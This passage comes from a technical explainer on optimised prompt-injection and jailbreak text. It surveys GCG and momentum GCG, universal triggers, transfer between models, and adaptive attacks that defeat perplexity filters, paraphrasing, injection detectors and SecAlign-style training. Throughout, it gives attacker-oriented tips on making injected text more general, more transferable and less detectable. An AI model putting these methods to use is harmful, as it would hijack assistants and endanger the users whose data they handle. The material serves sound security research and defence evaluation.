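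In both algorithms as written, the search moves to the best of the sampled candidates even if all of them are worse than the current text, so the loss can go up from one step to the next. This may help the search leave a text that no single replacement would improve, but the last text is not necessarily the best one found.

### Gradients from earlier steps

Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that plain GCG suits jailbreaks, where the attacker knows the context, but would probably converge too slowly or to poor solutions when the instruction and the data vary. They therefore add momentum, an old technique from neural network training that carries over information from earlier steps. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, had already used it in attacks on image classifiers to steady the direction of the updates and escape poor local solutions. Zhang and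 Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, added it to GCG for jailbreaks.

Write g_t for the gradient at step t. Momentum GCG draws up its shortlist from

G_t = g_t + δ · G_(t−1)

where δ is the momentum weight. Since G_(t−1) already contains the gradients before it, this expands to

G_t = g_t + δ·g_(t−1) + δ²·g_(t−2) + …

With a weight of 0.9, a gradient from 20 steps ago would count about 12% as much as a new one, and a gradient from 100 steps ago would count for almost nothing. Liu, Yu and colleagues use a weight of 1.0, so the update as they write it adds up all past gradients equally.

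There is a case for pooling gradients over many steps. A single gradient depends on the exact tokens around a position at that step, and a replacement may rank high because of a coincidence among them. A token that has ranked high over hundreds of steps probably helps in many different surroundings. Pooling also makes sense because only one token changes per step, so consecutive gradients refer to nearly the same text.

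The gradients accumulated over a whole search refer to different texts. A thousand steps, each replacing one token, would change each of the 150 positions between six and seven times on average, so almost nothing would remain of the text that the early gradients describe. Suppose that token b had a summed estimate of −2.9 next to a certain neighbour. The neighbour changes, and the new estimate for b is +1.0. The accumulated value is still −1.9, so b may stay on the shortlist although by the current estimate it would raise the loss. Momentum affects only the shortlist, and the search still measures the true loss before it keeps a replacement, so stale gradients mainly waste measurements. On balance momentum seems to help, since Liu, Yu and colleagues obtained lower losses and higher success rates with it than with plain GCG.

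In the paper's text, equation 5 defines G_t as the gradient of the loss, and the search selects its most negative values. Algorithm 1 instead negates the gradient and selects the largest values. Either version works, but a reimplementation that took the gradient from equation 5 and selected the largest values, as in Algorithm 1, would shortlist the replacements that should raise the loss most. In the toy example, the shortlist would be a and c instead of b and c. The search would still run and keep the best of these bad candidates, so a researcher could easily mistake the error for the model's resistance to the attack.

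### What a search costs

Liu, Yu and colleagues run 1,000 steps with 256 candidates each, on what they describe as five training samples. If these are five pairs of instruction and data, the search needs

1,000 × 256 × 5 = 1.28 million

loss evaluations, plus 5,000 gradient computations. Their formula allows another reading, since five instructions combined with five pieces of data would make 25 pairs and 6.4 million evaluations. But they also put the training set at 0.3% of the test data, which consists of 1,400 cases, and this fits five pairs in total.

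Measuring every single-token replacement instead of 256 would multiply the number of evaluations by 18,750, from 1.28 million to 24 billion. So the gradient, despite its errors, makes the search practical. Li and Liu (2025) estimate in *Logit-Gap Steering* that one universal GCG search for a jailbreak takes the equivalent of about 3.25 million forward passes, or 5.2 hours on one A100, a graphics processor common in data centres. At that speed, 1.28 million evaluations would take about two hours, or longer if the emails are long.

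The sender runs this search once for each warning he wants to plant, and can then send the text to any number of people. Testing a defence takes more searches. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 15 attack goals, so one round of searches takes about 19 million evaluations, and an adaptive test needs a new round for each defence. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of training pairs, which is a strong reason to keep the training set small, provided that a text optimised on five pairs still works on other requests.

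### Why one text can work for many requests

Researchers first met this question with images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one pattern v, too faint to notice, that changes a classifier's label for most images when added to them. Formally, the size of v must be at most ξ, and the probability that x + v gets a different label from the image x must be at least 1 − δ, where δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. They found such patterns for all six networks they tried. When the bound limited the largest change to any pixel, the patterns fooled the networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of images not used in the search. A pattern computed from only 500 images fooled one network on more than 30% of new images, even though the network distinguished 1,000 classes and the 500 images could not include an example of each.

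For each image, the smallest change that alters the label points towards the nearest boundary between two labels. If these directions were unrelated, no single pattern could work for most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the directions for many images lay mostly in a small subspace, so combinations of a few basic directions nearly accounted for them all. On new images, a random pattern of a given size fooled the network 10% of the time, a random pattern of the same size from a 100-dimensional shared subspace nearly 38%, and the universal pattern 85%. The shared subspace therefore explains a good part of the effect, and searching for the best direction within it adds the rest.

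The toy example has a similar structure. Candidate b leads because the gradients of the two requests partly agree. The sender can choose any 150 tokens, which gives him more freedom than someone who must keep a pattern invisible. Language models also learn in training to follow instructions in very different contexts, so a handwritten order to ignore the request is already a crude universal text. A better one probably exists among the 10^676 possible texts.

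Wallace and colleagues looked for universal texts in 2019, before people used language models as assistants. They targeted, among others, classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, putting a single ordinary negative word in front of the second made one model classify 99.43% as contradictions. This word was more strongly associated with contradiction than any other in the training data, and the models had learned to use that association as a shortcut.

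In the other direction, no trigger reliably made the models label a contradiction as a sentence that follows. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models judged this by how many words the two sentences share, and a fixed text cannot increase the overlap for every pair. There may therefore be no universal text when the desired output depends on how the text relates to an input the attacker doesn't know. The semi-dynamic and dynamic objectives avoid this problem only because language models, unlike these classifiers, can copy the user's instruction into the reply.

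Word associations explained less of the triggers' success against systems that answer questions about a paragraph. Triggers that Wallace and colleagues assembled from strongly associated words did only slightly better than the bare target answer. When they cut every question down to its first word, such as "who" or "where", the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". The systems evidently chose an answer of the right type with suitable text around it, and made little use of the rest of the question. This also explains why the attacker could exchange the answer. A trigger optimised for the answer "New York" worked on 46.7% of "where" questions, and on 49.2% when only the answer was changed to "Los Angeles". Pasquini and colleagues later designed their attack the same way, with a fixed trigger and an exchangeable payload.

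### What optimised texts do inside a model

More recent analyses examine what happens inside language models when an optimised text succeeds. They all study jailbreaks, in which the attacker appends the text to a harmful request.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The decisive effect occurred at a few tokens just before the reply begins, where GCG suffixes dominated the attention to an unusual degree and reduced the influence of the request itself. The effect was stronger for more universal suffixes. Optimising for this dominance made suffixes more universal even when the search used a single request, and suppressing it in the model weakened the attack with little harm to ordinary performance. These interventions make it more likely that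 the dominance causes the attack's success rather than merely accompanying it.

A suffix that overrides the influence of whatever precedes it will work with many requests. That would suit a static objective in prompt injection, where the sender wants the model to output only his warning. It suits the other two objectives less well, because the injected text must leave the user's instruction enough influence for the model to repeat it and respond to it.

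Li and Liu focus on the first token of the reply. A model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. They define the gap Δ as the highest logit among words that open a refusal minus the highest among words that open a compliant answer. On 520 harmful requests, the median gap of Llama-3.2-1B was 0.8 before it was trained to refuse and 12.7 after. At a gap of 12.7, the most likely opening of a refusal is about 330,000 times as probable as the most likely opening of a compliant answer.

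Let h_0 be the model's state after the request and h_i its state after the i-th token of the suffix. That token reduces the gap by F_i = Δ(h_(i−1)) − Δ(h_i), and Li and Liu's condition for success is

F_1 + F_2 + … + F_k ≥ Δ(h_0)

All the intermediate terms cancel, so the left side equals Δ(h_0) − Δ(h_k), and the condition means only that the gap is zero or less by the end of the suffix. But it suggests how one suffix can work for many requests. If a suffix reduces the gap by about the same amount on every request and can close the widest gap, it will close all the others too. Li and Liu searched for suffixes on 50 requests and counted a success if any of eight suffixes worked. On average over 13 models, they succeeded on 75.8% of those requests and on 77.0% of 470 new ones, as one would expect if the shift hardly depends on the request.

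Among the suffixes Li and Liu compared, those that closed the gap further tended to succeed more often. They caution that this is mainly a consistency check, because their method searches for suffixes that close the gap, but the pattern also held for random suffixes. The contributions of single tokens are harder to predict. Li and Liu score each token as if it came directly after the request. The correlation between this score and the reduction the token actually achieved in its place in the suffix was 0.60 for Gemma models, 0.42 for Llama and only 0.11 for Qwen. Li and Liu expect the approximation to get worse beyond about ten tokens, and an injected text of 150 tokens is far longer, which is another reason to measure the loss of whole texts.

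*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) relates a suffix's success to the "refusal direction", a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusing. Of the suffix properties examined, how far a suffix pushed the activations away from this direction best predicted whether it would transfer. Consistent with this, Li and Liu found that one of their suffixes moved the activations off the refusal direction 2.5 times as far as a random suffix did. Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B, without adding a suffix, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to 60%, and the suffix alone raised it to 52%.

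Both the gap and the refusal direction need changes before they apply to the email. An assistant that summarises a message is not refusing anything. The sender's target sentence competes with the opening of the ordinary reply, which might be "Yes" for one request and "The author" for another. The sender therefore has no fixed list of words to make less probable. The probe of Ye and colleagues, which measures whether a model processes a passage as coming from the user or from a tool, suggests a direction that might replace refusal. But a text that shifts this measure on one request might not shift it on every request.

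### No guarantee of a universal text

A best text always exists, because there are only finitely many texts of 150 tokens and one of them must have the lowest L(S), but the mathematics doesn't limit how high that lowest value is. If outside data had no influence on the opening of a model's reply, every S would have the same loss and the search could not find a better one. The evidence that good universal texts exist is therefore empirical. For jailbreaks it is strong, at least on older models. Zou and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each of two models, using 25 harmful requests each time. On 100 new requests, the suffix for Vicuna-7B succeeded 98 times on that model, and the suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 84 times on its own model.

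The search may also miss an effective text that exists. It changes one token at a time and tests only a tiny random sample of the possible changes. It can get stuck at a text that no single replacement improves, even if two replacements together would. When a search fails, for instance on a defended model, there may be no effective text, or the gradient may have pointed the wrong way.

A text with a very low training loss may still work poorly on other requests, because it may fit its training requests too closely. *AnchorRep* (2026) took jailbreak suffixes that GCG had optimised on one request each and tested them on others. Suffixes that ended the search with a loss of 1.5 or more, and so counted as failures, succeeded on other requests in 71.3% of attempts, compared with an average of 51.3% for all suffixes. The researchers suspect that a long search adapts a suffix to the wording of its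 own request, while a less optimised suffix keeps a more general effect. It is also possible that the failed suffixes came from requests that the model refuses very firmly. Such a request would leave a high loss and call for a more forceful suffix, which would then do well on easier requests.

Zou and colleagues saw a related pattern when they tested their suffixes on models not used in the search. The success rate on those models rose during the first half of the optimisation and fell during the second, while the training loss levelled off. The universal loss averages over several requests, which should reduce the risk of overfitting to a single one, but with five pairs it is unlikely to remove that risk. An attacker who wants the most general text would do better to test intermediate versions on held-out requests than to take the version with the lowest loss.

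## Experiments on undefended open models: how universal the texts are

A low training loss on five pairs doesn't show that a text works on other requests. In 2024, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested texts on new requests using Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from 2023. The model is out of date, so its success rates are poor evidence about current products, but the experiment gives a good idea of how far a text can generalise from very little training data.

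### Five training samples and 1,400 test cases

The user's instruction was one of seven language tasks, each with 200 pieces of data, mostly single sentences, pairs of sentences or text messages. Liu, Yu and colleagues added the injected text to the end of the data and used no defence.

They gave the attacker 15 goals, five for each objective. To create the goals, they asked ChatGPT for replies that a language model might give, rated for danger from 1 to 10, and adapted examples rated 5 or higher. The goals still vary widely in seriousness, from a command that deletes everything on the user's computer to advice on getting around a website's paywall.

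For each goal, momentum GCG used five training samples to produce a 150-token text. None of the samples contained the summarisation instruction. Five samples contain at most five instructions, so at least one of the other six tasks must also have been missing from training.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded under the scoring rules described earlier. GPT-4 judged relevance for the semi-dynamic and dynamic objectives.

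| Task | Static | Semi-dynamic | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting duplicate sentences | 84 | 12 | 63 |
| Correcting grammar | 92 | 52 | 26 |
| Detecting hate speech | 96 | 14 | 14 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 72 | 10 | 56 |
| Judging sentiment | 94 | 45 | 43 |
| Detecting spam | 92 | 43 | 9 |
| Summarising | 36 | 66 | 27 |
| Average | 81 | 35 | 34 |

Liu, Yu and colleagues report an average success rate of 50%, the mean of the three figures in the bottom row, but no single attacker would see that rate. On these tasks, the sender of the email would succeed about four times in five if he wanted only the warning, and about one time in three if he also wanted a relevant answer.

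Summarisation was the hardest task for the static objective and the easiest for the semi-dynamic one. Its absence from the training samples can't explain both results. Perhaps the model often printed the attacker's phrase and then summarised the text, which fails the static test but meets the semi-dynamic objective. The other differences are harder to explain. Spam detection and duplicate detection both call for a short label, yet dynamic attacks succeeded in 9% of cases on one and 63% on the other.

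The GPT-4 check made little difference, lowering the semi-dynamic average from 37% to 35% and the dynamic average from 39% to 34%. Its prompt is ambiguous because the question is whether the reply is relevant to the request, but the instructions are to answer "True" if the reply answers the request and "False" if it refuses. A typical dynamic reply says that the request must wait until the user sends private information. This is relevant but also a refusal, so the dynamic score depends partly on which criterion GPT-4 applied.

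The averages may also hide large differences between texts. An average of 35% could mean that all five semi-dynamic texts work about a third of the time, or that two work nearly always and three almost never. Liu, Yu and colleagues don't report the spread. The spread matters because the sender could test several texts on his own copy of the model and use only the best.

The data are also much shorter than most emails. The injected text is often longer than the sentence or message it follows, which probably helps it dominate the reply. These results therefore don't measure how well the same text would work at the end of a three-page document.

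### What momentum contributed

Liu, Yu and colleagues ran the same experiment with plain GCG. The figures are again percentages of successful attacks.

| Search | Static | Semi-dynamic, keyword only | Semi-dynamic, with GPT-4 check | Dynamic, keyword only | Dynamic, with GPT-4 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 79 | 21 | 14 | 34 | 29 |
| Momentum GCG | 81 | 37 | 35 | 39 | 34 |

The reported average improvement is 21%. About three quarters of it comes from the semi-dynamic objective, where the success rate rose from 14% to 35%. The gains of two points on the static objective and five on the dynamic one could easily be due to chance, because the search draws its candidates at random and each average rests on only five goals.

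On the semi-dynamic objective, a third of the replies that contained the attacker's keyword failed the relevance check with plain GCG, but hardly any did with momentum. The momentum texts apparently left more of the user's instruction intact. Plain GCG still averages 41% success over the three objectives, so most of the success comes from optimising the text, with or without momentum.

### Why every handwritten attack scored zero

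For comparison, Liu, Yu and colleagues tried three handwritten attacks. The simplest is an instruction to give the attacker's reply. Another combines several tricks, such as pretending that the user's request is already complete, and had performed well in the benchmark of Liu, Jia and colleagues. The third uses a long run of repeated characters, which had worked widely in an online game where players attacked each other's prompts. All three scored 0.00 on every task and objective.

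This result is surprising because the handwritten attacks had worked elsewhere. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute it to the attack goals, since earlier studies mostly had the model do some other harmless task, while here it had to produce something harmful. Llama-2-7B-chat was trained to refuse harmful requests, so an attack had to make the model treat outside data as an instruction and also get past its refusals, which made it partly a jailbreak. A gradient search lowers the loss on the target sentence whichever obstacle is in the way, but the handwritten texts address only the first. Perez and Ribeiro had already seen a much smaller effect of this kind on GPT-3, where hijacking succeeded somewhat less often with a hostile string than with a harmless one.

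The scoring changed as well. Under the exact-match rule, a model that follows a handwritten instruction but opens with "Sure, here it is" fails the static test. This favours the optimised texts, because their target sentence contains the exact phrase and the token that ends the reply. But it can't explain the zero scores on the other two objectives, where the keyword could appear anywhere in the reply.

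The comparison also favoured the search, which tested 256,000 candidate texts per goal on Llama-2 itself, whereas nobody adapted the handwritten attacks to that model. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same harmless goals, or let a person revise the handwritten texts after each failure. Without either change, the handwritten attacks' zero scores show only that three fixed recipes fail on harmful goals with this model.

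### One trigger for many orders

Pasquini and colleagues ran an experiment closer to that comparison. They optimised the Neural Exec triggers using payloads from a public collection of about 50,000 instructions for ordinary tasks. The prompts came from about a million possible combinations, including translation, question answering and work with code. This training material was far more varied than five samples.

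Each of four open models had its own trigger, with 15 tokens before the payload and 5 after it, which was tested on 100 new combinations of prompt and payload. The average success rate was 91%, and on Llama-3-8B it was about 95%. Another language model judged whether the reply carried out the payload. Replies that also did the user's task counted as successes, although the definition of a perfect trigger excludes them.

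On each model, the best of twelve handwritten triggers scored above zero on the same test, but at most half as high as the optimised trigger. On OpenChat3.5 it scored only about a fifth or a sixth as high. The search therefore has a large advantage even with ordinary payloads, but a much smaller one than the comparison with 0.00 suggests.

Pasquini and colleagues also wrote a new trigger by hand, borrowing patterns from the optimised ones, such as fragments of code. It beat the older handwritten triggers on every model they tried. A version that also imitated the models' role tags did about as well as the optimised triggers on the two Mistral models. So a person can write a very effective attack by hand once a search has shown what works on the model.

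Effective triggers also don't seem to be rare. Two searches for Mistral-7B that differed only in their random starting point produced triggers that worked equally well but shared only 5% of their tokens. A filter that recognises one trigger would therefore miss most others.

The 91% success rate applies when the injected text reaches the model in one piece. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software cuts documents into chunks and gives the model only those that best match the user's question. With chunks of 500 characters, a common setting, about 80% of the injected texts survived this process. If the surviving texts still worked 91% of the time, the overall success rate would be roughly 73%. Pasquini and colleagues designed their triggers for such applications, keeping each on a single line so that the software would be less likely to split it. A text of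 150 tokens like those of Liu, Yu and colleagues would often be longer than a chunk, and would probably do much worse.

### Three meanings of "universal"

Researchers call a text universal when it keeps working as something else changes, but they don't always mean the same thing:

- Across requests: the text works on new data, or on new requests of a similar kind.
- Across tasks: the text works whether the user wants a summary, a translation or a spam check.
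- Across models: the text works on models other than the one the attacker used for the search. This is transfer.

Wallace and colleagues called an attack universal if it stays the same for any input, and noted that such attacks often transfer to other models. They also warned that this first kind of universality lets anyone use a finished text without technical skill or access to the model. The sender of the email needs all three kinds of universality, because he has neither the user's request nor the weights of the model behind her assistant.

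Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether the texts work across data and across tasks. Within each task, the instruction stayed the same while the data changed 200 times, so the 96% success rate on hate speech detection is good evidence that static texts work across data. Success varied much more across tasks, from 36% to 96% for static texts and from 10% to 66% for semi-dynamic ones. Neural Exec varied prompts, data and payloads together, and its high average success rate suggests that more varied training helps, although the different goals and models could also explain it. The main results of both experiments come from attacks on the same model that was used for the search.

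### From one request to another

*AnchorRep* reports more recent jailbreak measurements on several models. The 51.3% average mentioned earlier for reused suffixes comes from trying 15 suffixes on 29 new requests with Mistral-7B.

On this model, suffixes found for one request often worked on requests about other subjects. Suffixes for cybercrime requests succeeded on 48% of other cybercrime requests, 79% of requests about other illegal acts and 100% of those about misinformation. In a separate test, running GCG for longer helped only a little. Suffixes from 10 steps worked on 30% of new requests, and suffixes from 500 steps worked on 36.2%.

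The other models behaved very differently. The table, again in percentages, compares suffixes used on the request they were made for with suffixes reused on other requests.

| Model | Suffix made for that request | Suffix made for another request |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 51.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 42 | 5.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 86 | under 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | under 1 |

(Elsewhere in *AnchorRep*, the second figure for Mistral-7B is 58%.)

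The low figure for Llama-3-8B is weak evidence about universality, because GCG hardly worked on that model. Vicuna-7B is more informative because it was the easiest of the four models to attack with a tailored suffix, yet almost no suffix made for one request worked on another. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' suggestion that suffixes work across requests only where a model's safety training is weak, since Vicuna's can't be very strong if 86% of tailored attacks succeeded.

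How the attackers made the suffixes probably matters more. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix for the same Vicuna model on 25 requests together, and it worked on nearly every new request. Their scoring was more lenient, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. Another likely factor is that the 15 suffixes in *AnchorRep* came from five different models. If the researchers used the same set on Vicuna, most of the suffixes had to work on a new model as well as a new request.

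An attacker has good reason to include several requests in the loss, because a text made for one request may turn out to be universal, as on Mistral-7B, but he can't count on it. The agent experiments on Qwen3-4B described earlier offer limited evidence that injected texts can also be universal on a newer model.

### From one model to another

Zou and colleagues had reported that jailbreak suffixes also transfer between models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this on 13 open models. They ran GCG on 25 harmful instructions for up to 24 hours at a time and made three suffixes for each source model or group of models. They then used a classifier to identify harmful replies. Since some models answer harmful instructions anyway, they counted only the increase in harmful replies when they added the suffix.

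They first made new suffixes on three groups of models that Zou and colleagues had used to produce transferable ones. Some of the new suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase in harmful replies was zero. Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between closely related models. Those made on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa.

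The models that resisted had all been trained for safety with preference optimisation, which adjusts a model according to judgements about which of its replies are better. Other models had only been fine-tuned to imitate good example replies. Some of these refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models, but a GCG search succeeded against them within its first few steps. A low rate of harmful replies to ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist optimised text.

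GCG often failed on preference-trained models, even when the suffix was tested on the model it was made for. The three suffixes made on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of them produced no harmful replies on the instructions they were made for. Zou and colleagues' success on the smaller Llama-2 model shows that a good suffix can exist for such a model, but the results of Meade and colleagues suggest that a single run of the search often won't find one, at least within a day. Meade and colleagues don't rule out transferable suffixes, and they reproduced some of the earlier results, including transfer to GPT-3.5.

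In the title of Meade and colleagues' paper, "universal" refers to transfer across models. They found that the suffixes did transfer across requests. On four fine-tuned models, suffixes made on 25 instructions raised the rate of harmful replies even more on 25 new instructions than on the original ones. The suffixes also worked on hate speech and controversial topics, which were absent from the training instructions, and worked less well but still noticeably on one other set of requests. Meade and colleagues warn that all these instructions have similar lengths, so the suffixes might do worse on longer ones. In the journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), they removed "universal" from the title and described the suffixes as "not consistently transferable".

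The newer *AnchorRep* measurements also show that transfer is irregular. The researchers made suffixes on five models, tried them on all five, and checked the apparent successes by hand. The suffixes succeeded in 8.4% of attempts on their own model and 4.5% on the others, and Mistral-7B accounted for nearly half of the successful transfers. In a larger set of models, the researchers measured how similarly pairs of models represent harmful requests internally. Within a model family, greater similarity was strongly associated with more transfer (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match). Between families the correlation was −0.34, so greater similarity was weakly associated with less transfer. Similarity is therefore hard to accept as a general explanation for transfer, and an attacker who doesn't know the target's family would gain little from measuring it.

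It isn't clear how much of this carries over to prompt injection. Preference training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but a false warning in a summary may not look like a harmful request. Llama-2-7B-chat is preference-trained, yet the static texts of Liu, Yu and colleagues succeeded on it 81% of the time. Their texts were also 150 tokens long, compared with 20 for Meade and colleagues, which gave the search a much larger space of possible texts. The type of goal and the length of the text may both have helped, but the two experiments' goals are too different for a comparison to separate these effects.

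Pasquini and colleagues found that how well an injected text transfers to other models depends on where the search starts. When they started from a handwritten trigger instead of random tokens, the result was slightly less effective on the model they had optimised it for but transferred better to others. The optimised version kept some ordinary wording, such as a garbled order to drop the current question. Most models can understand such wording, whereas a string of unrelated fragments may depend on one model's quirks. The sender of the email has to guess which model will process his text, so better transfer would be worth a slight loss of effectiveness on his own copy.

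## Gradient-based tests of defences with full access to the model

When a gradient search finds no text that works against a defended model, the reported success rate is zero, even if such a text exists and the search missed it.

Researchers ran into this problem with image classifiers years earlier. Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of every pixel to one of eight levels before the classifier processes the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change still moves the pixel to the next level, and the classifier may be as easy to fool as before. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that such defences can fail once the attacker works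 around the missing gradient. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) similarly argued for designing a new attack for each defence.

Similarly, if a second model paraphrases the email before the assistant reads it, the gradient can't pass from the assistant's reply back to the injected text, because the second model's choice of discrete tokens isn't differentiable. The attacker can still run the whole system on a candidate text and measure the loss.

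Other defences change the data at random, for example by splitting its tokens in a different way each time. A text that works with one split may fail with the next. Expectation over transformation deals with this by minimising the average loss over the random changes:

L(S) = Σ_n Σ_m E_t [ J(S, I_n, D_m, t) ]

Here t is a random transformation that the defence applies to the data, and E_t is the average over all such transformations, which the attacker estimates from a few random draws. The injected text then has to work for many transformations as well as many requests.

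### Five defences in 2024

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested their universal texts against five defences on Llama-2-7B-chat. Two defences alter the data, one by paraphrasing it and the other by breaking its tokens into smaller ones. The other three alter the prompt. One encloses the data in triple quotation marks, one warns the model to ignore instructions in the data, and one (the "sandwich") adds a reminder of the user's request. The researchers first reused the texts they had optimised with no defence in place. They then ran new searches with expectation over transformation, again on five training samples.

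They report that success fell by 32% without adaptation, and that with adaptation it "recovered to 85% of its original performance". The undefended rate was 81%, so if both figures are relative to it, success fell to about 55% and recovered to about 69%. But they also write that the adapted attacks did better than attacks on the undefended model, which doesn't fit an average of 69%. In a figure caption, they claim greater effectiveness only "in certain instances", so perhaps the adapted texts beat 81% on some defences and fell well short on others. Alternatively, 85% may be the success rate itself, which would exceed 81%. On either reading, the test without adaptation overestimated robustness, by 14 percentage points if the 85% is relative and by 30 if it is the success rate.

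The three defences that alter the prompt consistently failed even against the old texts. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to universality, since a text that works with many prompts probably also works when a prompt contains a few extra words of warning. If those three defences had no effect, the two that alter the data would have to cut success by 80% on average to produce an average drop of 32% over all five.

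These results cover only the static objective, where the attack was already strongest. None of the five defences was a perplexity filter. Liu, Yu and colleagues concede that their method is weak against such filters, but object that the filters take a lot of computation because they need extra runs of a language model.

### Eight defences for agents

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences, including a perplexity filter. They used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated tool use. In half of the cases, the attacker orders the agent to take a harmful action, such as making a payment. In the other half, the attacker orders it to look up private data and send it to them. One agent used Vicuna-7B with a prompt explaining how to call tools, and the other used Llama3-8B, which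 its developer had already trained to call them. They tested only six defences on the Llama3-8B agent because its built-in format ruled out the other two.

Without any defence, handwritten orders succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Most defences lowered these rates, the best of them to around 12% on Vicuna. Zhan and colleagues then added an optimised string to each order and included the defence in the search. For a detector, the loss also rewarded strings that made the detector classify the text as harmless. For paraphrasing, they searched for a text that would still work once paraphrased, and for the perplexity filter, they kept the string reasonably fluent. Every adapted attack succeeded in more than 50% of cases on both agents.

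Perplexity filters and paraphrasing are the two defences designed specifically against optimised strings. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeed against each defence, both when the strings are optimised on the undefended agent and when they are optimised against the defence.

| Defence | Agent | Optimised without the defence | Optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24 | 76 |
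| Perplexity filter | Llama3-8B | 22 | 61 |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53 | 79 |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8 | 54 |

The perplexity filter flagged 65% of the ordinary GCG strings but only 1% of the adapted ones. A detector fine-tuned to recognise prompt injection flagged 61% of the handwritten instructions, but only 1% of the adapted strings on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. Liu, Yu and colleagues were therefore right that their own strings had this weakness, but it doesn't apply to optimised text in general.

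Zhan and colleagues point out that the adapted attacks succeed more often than the original attacks did on undefended agents. This comparison is a little unfair to the defences because the undefended rates of 56% and 9% come from handwritten instructions, and an optimised string would probably have done much better on an undefended agent too. The results show that each defence can fail most of the time, but not that the defences make no difference against an attacker who optimises.

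Before the attacks were adapted to the defences, the sandwich defence looked strong on the Vicuna agent partly because it produced more invalid outputs, such as endless repetition. In those cases the attack failed because the agent had stopped working. When Zhan and colleagues counted only valid outputs, the sandwich defence still did better than the other changes to the prompt. They didn't measure how any of the defences affected the agents in ordinary use.

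The attacker in this study has the weights of the agent and the detector, knows every prompt, and optimises a separate string for each case, so he also knows what the user asked. The sender of the email knows none of this. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone, and they acknowledge that several detectors together might catch more. An attacker would then have to evade all of them with one string.

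### Training a model to ignore orders in data

Most of these defences leave the model unchanged. A more ambitious group trains the model to treat outside data differently, and researchers have attacked these defences repeatedly since 2024.

StruQ is the oldest member of the family. It marks off the data with special tokens and filters those tokens out of anything an outsider has written, so that outsiders can't forge the boundary. The developers then fine-tune the model on ordinary examples and on examples with an instruction planted in the data, where the correct reply ignores the planted instruction. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) reports that known handwritten attacks succeed against StruQ in close to 0% of cases, but GCG succeeds in about 60%.

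Its successor, SecAlign, uses the same kind of boundary but trains on pairs of replies. Suppose the user wants a summary of an email, and the developers have planted a question about the history of yoga in the email. The preferred reply y_w is the summary, and the rejected reply y_l is an answer about yoga. Training minimises the loss of direct preference optimisation:

−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

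Here x is the whole prompt, π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before training, β is a constant (often 0.1), and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the summary 10 times as probable and the answer about yoga 1,000 times less probable, the loss falls to about 0.34.

StruQ mainly teaches the model what to write, whereas SecAlign's loss also makes the reply that the attacker wants less likely. However, SecAlign trains only on injections written as simple sentences, so only testing can show whether the defence extends to strings of odd tokens that resemble no training example. The first results were encouraging, as SecAlign reported that GCG succeeded in about 0% of cases.

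*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, later applied SecAlign to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and tested it as an agent in AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 6.2% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. SecAlign's training examples had always placed the injection at the end of the data. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent's prompt was often the user's own request.

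For Meta-SecAlign, Chen and colleagues put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning instead, and trained the model on its own earlier replies rather than those from an older model. The new 70B model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, and attacks succeeded in 1.9% of cases.

Chen and colleagues also tested Meta-SecAlign on 208 simpler cases in which the injected instruction is to print the word "Hacked". They tried six handwritten versions of the instruction and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. It succeeded in 95.7% of cases against the undefended 70B model and in 0.5%, or one case, against Meta-SecAlign. They then ran GCG on the same cases, with a 20-token string after the instruction. The table gives its success rates in per cent.

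| Base model | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 28.8 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

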